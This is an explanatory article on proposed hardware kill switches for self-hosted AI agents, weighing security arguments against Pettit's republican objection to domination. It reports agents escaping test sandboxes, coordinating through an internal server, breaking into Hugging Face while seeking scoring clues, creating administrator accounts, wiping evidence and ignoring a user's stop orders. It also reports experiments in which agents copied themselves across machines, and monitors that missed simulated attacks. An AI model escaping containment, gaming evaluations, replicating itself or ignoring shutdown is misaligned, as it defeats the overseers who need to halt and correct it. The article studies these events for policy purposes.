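# A hardware override as an emergency backstop against rogue self-hosted AI agents

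## Self-hosted agents and who can stop them

A hardware override is a mechanism in a computer chip that lets someone other than the chip's owner stop it from computing. The proposed overrides are for AI accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors) that do the arithmetic AI models need. One use advocates propose is the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI agent that someone runs privately from a downloaded model, where no company can switch it off. Opponents object that whoever can halt that agent can also halt everyone else's agents.

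An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and turns its text into action. In *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, Newport (2026) describes a loop in which the harness prompts the model for a plan, prompts it again for the code that a particular step requires, and carries the step out. An agent can't continue unless both are running, because the model produces the next step and the harness executes it.

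The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, set by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open weights. The developer cannot recall them, because a downloaded copy works without any contact with the developer.

### Three ways to run an agent

In a company's hosted agent, the harness and the model both run on computers that the company controls, which the customer reaches through a browser or an app. The company can end a session, close the account or turn off the servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent was using. Large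 systems run across many machines and can't be shut down with a single switch, but the company controls all of those machines.

Detecting a rogue agent is harder than stopping it. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitors ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and never caught 20 of the others.

Many people instead install a harness on their own computer and connect it to a company's model over the internet. Every step the agent takes requires a new response from the company's servers, although the agent looks private to its owner because it runs on their machine, reads their files and keeps working overnight. The company can stop the agent by refusing its requests or closing the account, but only until the owner connects it to another model. The owner can also kill the program or unplug the machine.

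A self-hosted agent is one whose harness and model weights both run on hardware its operator controls. It has no account to close and no provider to telephone. The owner can still unplug it, and that is the only one of these stops that remains. (Someone who runs open weights on a rented server is a borderline case, since the company that owns the server can shut it down.)

People can switch quickly from a company's model to a self-hosted one, and they can have good reasons to do so. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and datasets, describes one such switch in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). While investigating a break-in in July 2026, its staff sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2,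 an open-weight model they ran on their own infrastructure, where no provider could block their requests.

News reports often don't distinguish between a home harness and a self-hosted agent. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) lists among the year's incidents an Asia-Pacific government's loss of 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". That phrase could equally mean a freely available harness that calls a company's model or open weights running on the attacker's own machines. A provider could have cut the swarm off only in the first case, because the second involves no provider.

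### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of agents acting outside their limits did not involve self-hosting. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no intended route to the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They then exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet.

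In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 were mostly looking for clues to how the test scored them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

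The headline on ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) fairly describes the agents' conduct but is misleading about who could stop them. OpenAI owned the computers and the weights, so its staff needed nobody's permission to act. Once they understood what was happening, on 19 and 20 July, they stopped the evaluation runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. By 23 July they had locked away the weights and reported that the related workloads were shut down. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible.

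They were also late. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the package server offline and repaired it after the agents' traffic had crashed it. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them.

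By the time OpenAI halted the runs, the intrusion into Hugging Face had been over for about a week. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The halt did interrupt agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version of the model, which the first sweep had missed. So even an owner with complete authority, a security team and control of every machine needed several weeks and two passes to stop its agents.

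OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a tighter rule for the most severe alerts, requiring responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same post forecasts that other companies' models, "including open-source ones", will soon be about as capable. That makes the dispute over self-hosted agents urgent, because similar agents could then run on hardware whose owner has no security team or doesn't want to stop them.

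### Malicious and careless owners

A malicious owner will not stop the agent, because it is doing what the owner wants. Warning the owner is useless, and the owner may also try to defeat any outside mechanism for stopping the agent. In its technical report, OpenAI treats deliberate attacks by groups of agents controlled by human criminals as a credible near-term threat.

A careless owner is willing to stop the agent but does not notice what it is doing, misjudges it, or cannot act. OpenAI was careless in this sense on 27 June. In a smaller case in February 2026, an agent began deleting the inbox of the AI researcher Summer Yue, who had told it to ask before acting on her email. Yue typed orders on her phone for it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer at home and kill the processes by hand. She was paying attention and knew what to do, but she would have lost the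 inbox if she had been on an aeroplane.

A careless owner has no reason to tamper with the chip and may be grateful for the halt, though a phone call to the owner would often be enough. The case for an override is strongest when the owner is malicious, but that is also when an override is hardest to engineer, because it has to work while someone with physical possession of the chip is trying to break it.

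### What "rogue" covers

People apply the word "rogue" to different kinds of events. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines by what went wrong: agents at OpenAI that used exploits to escape containment, a misconfigured test at Anthropic, a weakness in the trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study, which was not an accident.

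For deciding who could stop an agent, a more useful scheme is the one that Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, proposes. It has four types:

- Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. It has happened.
- Breaking out is getting past the limits that the agent's own operator has set around it. It has happened too, and the July incident involved both.
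- Full escape goes further, to an AI that runs somewhere beyond its operator's control. Sourbut counts it as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".
- Infiltration is the work of an AI acting as an insider in an organisation that trusts it. This is also still hypothetical.

An AI agent can break into other systems without escaping containment. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents under test had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence (Fortune, 2026). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, written that August, noted that every incident reported by then had come from tests of hacking ability, and that only the Hugging Face attack had involved a breakout.

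A self-hosted agent whose malicious owner wants it to attack strangers has nothing to break out of, because the owner will connect it to the internet. Full escape is also less of a special danger when anyone can already download the weights. That leaves breaking in, the most ordinary of the four categories, which an agent may do while following its instructions perfectly.

Some critics, including Newport, reject the word "rogue" altogether. Newport argues that nothing went rogue in July, since the system was built to hack and OpenAI was sloppy about where it pointed it. That is a reasonable complaint about blame, though Newport passes quickly over the agents' recorded remarks that Hugging Face was outside their task. The distinction hardly matters for an override, because the victim needs the break-in to end whether or not the agent obeyed its owner.

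### Two forms of override, two kinds of halt

The simplest hardware override is an off signal. The chip computes as usual until it receives a properly signed order to stop, so it keeps working if the network fails. For the same reason, an owner can keep the chip running by blocking the signal, for instance by disconnecting the chip from the network.

In a default-off design, the chip runs only while it holds an unexpired licence, a signed permission to run for a limited time or amount of work. The person or body that signs renewals is the authoriser, who can halt the chip by declining to sign. The owner can no longer avoid a shutdown by disconnecting the chip, since that also cuts off renewals. Because the chip stops without renewals, the design is often called a dead man's switch. A lost connection or a failure at the authoriser's office will also eventually stop chips whose owners have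 done nothing wrong.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip of this kind in 2024, Axios reports. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank believes they would need hardening against determined attempts to circumvent them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip.

Either form allows two kinds of halt. A targeted halt stops particular identified chips. A general halt stops all chips that carry the override, or a whole class of them, such as one model of accelerator or every chip in one country.

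A targeted halt is much less drastic than a general one, but someone must first find out which chips are running the agent. Hugging Face could not do that in July. Its investigators saw thousands of actions coming from short-lived sandboxes, while the controlling software moved between public services. When they published their account, they did not know whether the agent used a company's model or an open-weight one. The link to OpenAI emerged only because OpenAI was examining its own systems and got in touch, which a malicious owner hosting their own agent would not have done.

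A general halt doesn't require such knowledge, but it would also stop hospitals, laboratories and ordinary users who had nothing to do with the attack, and it could stop the defenders. If someone had ordered one in July, and Hugging Face's accelerators had carried the override, it would have shut down the GLM-5.2 model that the company was using to investigate the attack.

An override of either form also gives its holder the power to interfere with other people's chips at any time, even if the holder never uses it. The dispute is over whether the chance of stopping a dangerous self-hosted agent, when its owner cannot or will not, justifies giving anyone that power.

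## The argument that the chip is the last place left to act

Supporters of an override argue by elimination. They go through the parties who might stop a dangerous self-hosted agent, give a reason why each could fail, and end up at the chip. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. No provider can cut the agent off.
2. The owner will not stop the agent, or cannot.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them.
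4. Outside defences, such as security software on the victims' machines or a police raid, may fail or come too late.
5. The agent must run on a chip.
6. Few firms make chips that can run a capable agent, so a handful of decisions could put an override into most new ones.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. One is that the chip is the only defence left. The other, much weaker, is that an override would be a useful extra layer that might work when the other defences fail.

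The premises establish at most the weak conclusion, because premise 4 is only that outside defences *may* fail. The strong conclusion requires the much larger claim that they fail reliably, at least against the agents that matter most. Whether it is true depends on how well patches, network operators and police perform without the owner's help.

The value of an override depends heavily on which conclusion is true. If the other defences miss a fraction *p* of dangerous self-hosted agents, and the override stops a fraction *q* of those, then the override stops a fraction *p* × *q* of all such agents. The strong conclusion implies that *p* is 1. If, for illustration, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, the override stops 5 agents in every 100.

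The two fractions are also linked, because the skilled and determined owners whose agents get past every other safeguard are the most likely to have disabled the override. An override that works nine times in ten on ordinary owners' machines could work much less often on theirs.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a self-hosted agent, so the open question is how many dangerous agents are self-hosted. Premise 5 is true of all software, but the argument needs the stronger premise that the agent's chip carries the override. People already own many capable chips built without one. Premise 6 describes the current market, in which Nvidia designs most AI accelerators. It supports the argument less as capable models shrink, because the override would then have to be in cheaper, more common chips.

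### A shutdown law that stops at the provider

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the government order them to use it, but it doesn't cover self-hosted agents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

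*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes two recent events the sponsors had in mind. One was OpenAI's July incident. In the other, the Department of Commerce used an export law, "awkwardly" in the sponsors' view, to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. In both cases, the government could find a company that controlled the model.

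A draft of the bill dated 13 July covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill applies to a company only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

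Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that such an incident had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
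- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Events during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" don't count. That leaves some doubt about whether the incident the sponsors cite would count, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, and the company could answer that the test was still running.

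An emergency order would take effect without waiting for an appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions.

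None of this applies to a self-hosted agent. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in a television interview on 6 August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though they might later become "part of the alert system". In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, he explained, much as in premise 3, that once a company releases a model onto the internet, people take it and change whatever they want.

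The bill's text supports his claim. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home doesn't offer a hosted service or earn $500 million in revenue from it. The bill also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A big company that publishes a model's weights and sells hosted access to it could fall under the bill, but an order would shut down the company's servers and leave every downloaded copy running.

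The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so a later rule might cover more of the companies that publish open weights. Those companies still couldn't comply with an order to shut down copies on other people's machines. Extending the duty to owners would help with careless ones, but the government would have to find a malicious owner first, and that owner would ignore the order. To reach that owner's agent, a legislator would need to put the duty on someone else who can carry it out, and the firms in premise 6 are the obvious candidates.

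### Experiments with agents that copy themselves

Two research groups showed in 2026 that open-weight agents can spread between machines without any provider. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and people can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. Their worm combined a harness with an open-weight model to make a separate plan for each machine it encountered. The team used an unmodified model, published in 2025, that fits on a single graphics processor.

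The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one weakness they had planted. They ran 15 seven-day trials, with no human help after launch. On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but a machine that resisted one copy faced fresh attempts from others.

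The experiment also shows how such a worm depends on chips. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics processors. Copies on the other 28 could not run the model and had to send their requests to a machine that could. The team had 30 real graphics processors for all its simulated networks, so in the main trials a shared pool of them handled the requests.

In a separate test of whether the worm could seize more computing power, it installed the model on a captured graphics processor and launched a copy there in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore measures how far the worm spreads when it already has computing power.

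Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would be irrelevant to stopping a worm like this, which is premise 1 in practice. Their safety precautions also support the case for hardware. Because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on the machine it occupied, the team contained it from the software layer beneath the virtual machines, which it could not reach. An advocate of overrides can fairly say that a chip mechanism applies the same principle one level further down.

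The worm fits premise 2 less well. It runs on hijacked chips, whose owners would gladly switch them off if they knew. These owners would not resist a halt, but a warning or ordinary security software might also be enough to stop the worm.

The other experiment came from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent on one machine to break into a second, copy its own weights and harness there, and start a working copy of itself. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

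The best-performing open-weight model tested was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and ran on a single accelerator. It refused the task in 11 of 59 runs. In the other 48, it produced 16 working copies, a rate of 33% (or 27% if refusals count as failures). A model from the same family with 122 billion weights refused much more often and succeeded in 19% of the runs where it didn't refuse.

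The researchers also tested a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the 27-billion-weight model one instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself there, which then attacked the third, and so on. The chain had completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes when the researchers stopped it.

That single demonstration is little evidence of how often chains succeed. In a separate series with the larger model, the success rates at the three successive hops were 19%, 9% and 6%, excluding refusals. If each hop allowed only one attempt and the outcomes were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. A real attacker could retry, as the worm in the other experiment did to overcome its failures.

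Both groups gave their agents easy targets:

- In the Palisade tests, each target had one planted weakness of low difficulty and no defensive software, and it stored login details where an intruder could find them. The instructions also named the target. Air and colleagues expect that, outside the laboratory, finding a vulnerable server with a suitable graphics processor would be the main obstacle.
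- In the worm trials, every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other one, and none ran security software. The worm's authors therefore make no claim about how it would fare against defenders who were trying to stop it.

The researchers also told the models to do all this, so the experiments measure the models' ability to replicate but not their inclination to. This limit matters mainly for careless owners, whose agents would have to start copying themselves unprompted, since a malicious owner will give the same instruction the researchers did. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

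The results support some of the hardware premises and weaken others. An agent that copies itself still needs a suitable chip, or a connection to one, at every stage, which supports premise 5. But Air and colleagues estimate that renting an accelerator that can run their best open-weight model costs one or two dollars an hour, and they expect models of that size to fit on high-end consumer cards. The graphics processors in the worm experiment belonged to classes that have sold in the millions. An override in only the newest data-centre chips would miss most of that hardware.

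How fast an agent spreads matters to premise 4. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert defender time to respond. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare that with a 2024 median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. They warn that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has spread this way, and a general halt would be an attempt to build one.

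### What attackers used in 2026

A real attack supports premise 1 only if the attacker controlled the hardware the model ran on. Reports often leave this unclear, as in the case of the "swarm of open-source agents".

ARTEX, the most widespread of the year's criminal tools, is a harness that connects a language model to hacking software and carries out an intrusion with little human direction. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI's alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), links ARTEX to the theft from South Korean financial institutions of personal information about some 67,000 people. It also says that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

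Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for the attacks, but its use continued. Other people had already copied the code, and a security company later sorted 184 samples into 11 families of copies, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). In early November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that 1,465 internet hosts were running exposed installations. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI cited more than 1,600 exposed control panels and said it suspected there were many more behind firewalls.

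This is good evidence for premise 3, since published weights are also files that people can copy in the same way. It is weak evidence for premise 1, because ARTEX contains no model of its own. Its users can connect it to Claude or GPT, which run on company servers, or to models whose weights they can download. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers mostly chose the cheap Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

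DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access through its own servers, so knowing that an attacker used a DeepSeek model doesn't establish where it ran. In one campaign that Amazon investigated, the attackers clearly used a provider, because they paid for the model with stolen keys to AI accounts. Providers could have cancelled those keys, but the attackers were using the model to find replacements.

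In early December the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other technical signs for spotting ARTEX. The bureau reportedly wants organisations to contain attacks automatically and to require human approval for payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). These measures apply to the victims' own networks, so the FBI is still relying on the outside defences doubted in premise 4.

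The Silent Lynx case looks at first like a better fit. Silent Lynx is a hacking group that researchers link, with medium confidence, to Kazakhstan. It left one of its servers open to the internet, where the security company CloudSEK found records of an AI agent the group had used while spying on Central Asian governments. The stolen files included more than 2,000 documents addressed to or routed through Tajikistan's Ministry of Defence. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an open-source harness called Hermes that mainly used DeepSeek's models and had permission to run some destructive commands without asking for approval.

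IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026) reports that Hermes sent its requests through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes them on to model providers, so it was not a self-hosted agent. Most requests went to a DeepSeek model and some to Google's Gemini. OpenRouter could have closed the account, and the providers could have refused the requests. The agent was nevertheless still working in early October, when its operator had it wipe logs. The case therefore points to poor detection by providers and intermediaries rather than a loss of their power to act.

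Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker using Hermes with DeepSeek. The attacker connected to the model through DeepSeek's own interface, so a company was again answering the requests.

The closest match to premise 1 is an advertisement for a criminal hacking tool, which the security company Trellix describes. The seller offers the tool for self-hosting, so no provider keeps records of its use or can ban the buyer. Trellix could not verify that the tool works as advertised, but the advertisement shows that sellers expect criminals to value an agent that no company can switch off.

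None of these cases is a confirmed attack by a self-hosted agent, so for now the experiments are better evidence for the argument than the crimes are. Investigators may be missing some attacks, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no account records for a provider to find. CloudSEK learned how the Silent Lynx agent worked only because the group forgot to secure a folder. Attackers who lose access to hosted models also have a reason to switch to self-hosted ones, as Hugging Face's defenders did in July.

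### The philosophical version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general form of the argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

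Bostrom argues that we may simply have been lucky that nuclear explosions are hard to set off. He imagines that anyone could have caused one with an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have controlled such common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a large population would include a few people who did.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, the world has limited ability to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. Bostrom considers several ways out and gives most attention to much stronger preventive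 policing and global governance.

A sufficiently capable open-weight agent could be a black ball of the kind in the nuclear example. Anyone could download it, and a destructive owner would need no one's cooperation. The override would then be preventive policing that acts on the hardware. It would be far less intrusive than the most extreme measure Bostrom discusses, in which everyone wears a device that continuously films and records them.

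The main reply is that a government able to stop any dangerous act by any individual could also suppress opposition indefinitely, which would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts this danger and notes that stronger policing could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. His hypothesis is conditional, so it does not by itself show that a particular control is worth having. A supporter of the override still has to show that an agent is a black ball and that a chip mechanism would stop it.

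Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The attacks of 2026 fall far short of that. The theft of 67,000 people's details is a serious crime, but societies can absorb it. Supporters can fairly answer that chips take years to design and replace, so a government that waits for a black ball will have no override when it needs one. That justifies preparing for a risk before it materialises, but establishing how large the risk is requires separate evidence.

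### Chips that refuse uncertified models

A 2026 proposal applies premise 6 before an agent starts running. Graphics processors would load a model only if it had a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The idea is modeled on the web, where independent authorities issue certificates that help browsers check that they have an encrypted connection to the right site. Someone could still download a dangerous model's weights, but no modern chip would run them.

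The proposal acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. Its substitute is to certify that a model is the original version released by its developer. The chip would reject copies that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. This would also block researchers and hobbyists who modify models harmlessly, so the proposal suggests applying the rule only to especially powerful models.

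The two experiments show how much this version would miss. Both teams used unmodified open-weight models, which a certificate of originality would have allowed to load. The models were also small enough to run on one or two accelerators, so a rule limited to the most powerful models might have exempted them. In the worm experiment, the danger came largely from the harness, which supplied the technical knowledge that a small model lacks, and the chip would not check the harness.

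The check's proposed location is another weakness. It would sit in CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programs use its graphics processors. That would make it easier to introduce than a new circuit but also easier to attack, since an owner with full control of a machine can alter or replace its software. Owners could also keep older chips with older versions of CUDA. The proposal's answer is that future models will run efficiently only on newer hardware, but that is least true of the small models in the experiments.

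A check at loading also cannot stop an agent that has already passed it. For the scheme to work as an emergency stop, the certifier would need a way to withdraw a certificate, and the chip would have to keep checking that the certificate was still valid. The certifier would then be an authoriser in a default-off design, able to stop a model on every chip that runs it.

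## The argument against giving anyone a standing switch

Some opponents of an override think that owners lose freedom by depending on an authoriser's permission, even if the authoriser never halts a chip. If it renewed every licence on time for fifty years, nobody would have interfered with the owners, but they could have run their machines only because the authoriser kept allowing it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997), named for a tradition of thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In a later formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Pettit calls subjection to such a capacity domination. On the more common view, people are free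 to the extent that nobody actually interferes with their choices.

The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explains that for the Romans, having a master at all made a person unfree. The Encyclopedia adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods, stays on his good side, and so suffers less interference every year. The common view, that freedom is only the absence of interference, awkwardly implies that he becomes freer by flattering his master.

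"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, rather than random or unjust, and philosophers disagree about what counts as control. Some think power is controlled if rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. Others, including Pettit in his later work, think the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for it tonight, Bob can refuse without dominating her, because he is following her own instructions.

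### Domination and personal agents

An importer might rely on a self-hosted agent to pay her suppliers, answer her letters, bargain with freight companies and watch her network for intruders. A halt would stop all of this at once. Invoices due during the halt would go unpaid, and a freight company whose own agent was still running could push for better terms while she had no agent to negotiate for her. If the halt was a response to a wave of attacks, she would also lose her defences while the attacks were under way.

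The authoriser would still have much less power over the importer than a master has over a slave. It could not read her letters or redirect her payments, and she could go back to doing the work by hand, though that fallback becomes less useful the longer she has relied on the agent. According to the Encyclopedia, domination can be reduced by curbing the power itself or by making its subjects less dependent on whoever holds it. The importer could make herself less dependent by keeping a spare machine with an old chip that has no override.

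In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. If the importer wants to criticise her licensing office in a newspaper, she has a reason to keep quiet, even if nobody in that office has ever heard of her. This self-censorship leaves no record, so the harm is hard for opponents to measure or supporters to disprove.

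In the cupboard example, the objection would not apply if the importer had asked for the override and could cancel it on a day's notice, because the authoriser would then be in Bob's position. But a malicious owner would also cancel it, so individual owners can't control an override meant to stop malicious owners. Control over it has to come from laws, elections or safeguards such as requiring several key-holders to agree.

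Elections don't protect chip owners abroad. Someone in Kenya whose chip needs renewals from an office in Washington has no vote over that office, however democratic the United States is. Pettit's followers use a similar example, a colony whose imperial ruler mostly neglects it. The Encyclopedia quotes Joseph Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that a power able to compel the lightly governed American colonies to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

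### Whether domination is more than a risk of interference

The main philosophical objection to Pettit is that domination is an obscure name for the familiar idea of how secure people are against interference. William Paley made a version of this objection in 1785, and its modern defenders include Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. On their view, the override's importance depends only on how likely a halt is and how much it would prevent the owner from doing.

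Suppose, for illustration, that the importer faces a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that the authoriser wrongly halts her chip and ruins her business. Suppose the override also lowers her yearly chance of ruin by someone else's agent from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It then removes fifty times as much risk as it adds. Critics of Pettit could conclude that the override makes her freer, but Pettit would still say it has given her a master.

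Pettit replies that it matters how people become secure from interference. Having a master with an exceptionally good character is one way, but it doesn't make him any less of a master, which is what republicans want.

This reply shows that the two ideas are distinct, but not how much domination matters when nobody interferes. The Encyclopedia treats republican freedom as one good that may conflict with others. For example, a parent's power over a child is partly arbitrary, but few people would abolish it. Someone who expects an override to prevent a catastrophe can accept Pettit's whole account and still want the override.

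Much of the objection also holds when stated in the critics' own terms. A mechanism built into a chip lasts as long as the chip does, through every election or reorganisation that changes the officials who control it. The figure of 1 in 100,000 would have to hold for people who have not yet taken office, under laws that do not yet exist. An owner who trusts the current authoriser has little basis for estimating the risk from the next one.

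Pettit's theory can also support an override, because republicans worry about private domination as well as public. The Encyclopedia describes a society without criminal and civil law as one in which the stronger party's whim governs everyone else. A person whose agent can empty the neighbours' bank accounts at will dominates them. A republican could therefore favour an override under strict public control, and would object chiefly to a switch whose holder answers to nobody.

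### Obedience without a halt

The holder of a switch can also threaten to use it unless an owner meets a demand. The owner has reason to give in when obeying costs less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that refusal leads to a halt and *L* is what the halt would cost. If a month without her agent would cost the importer $50,000, and she puts the chance of a halt at 2%, she has reason to accept any demand that costs her less than $1,000. As people hand over more of their affairs to agents, *L* grows, so a threat can work even if the owner thinks a halt is less likely.

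A general halt makes a poor threat against an individual because it would damage the economy that the holder of the switch also depends on, so few people would believe the threat. A targeted halt is the form of the power that an official could most easily use to bully someone, since it would do the official almost no harm. Supporters present it as the mild form because it spares bystanders.

Officials made a threat of this kind in a recent dispute, though they threatened exclusion from government business rather than the use of a switch in a chip. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

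The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

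Anthropic refused on 26 February. The president announced a government-wide ban the next day, and some agencies cut off access immediately. The four-page memorandum containing the government's entire rationale is dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The court found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a hostile company, and it is much easier to explain as bargaining.

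The threat may also have affected companies that never received it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in a parallel case in Washington, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If the replacement agreed quietly, a court would have nothing to review.

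Anthropic could resist because it had many other customers, and on 26 March, 23 days after the designation, it won a preliminary injunction against the measures it had challenged in California. An importer with a single machine would find it harder to wait for a court, because the halt would stop her business on the first day.

### Exempt chips and the danger of a coup

A general halt would probably never cover every chip. A government that ordered one would want its own radar, military networks and emergency services to keep working, so it would exempt their chips in advance. Once the halt began, the people who controlled the exempt chips would still have working AI agents, while everyone who relied on chips with the override would not.

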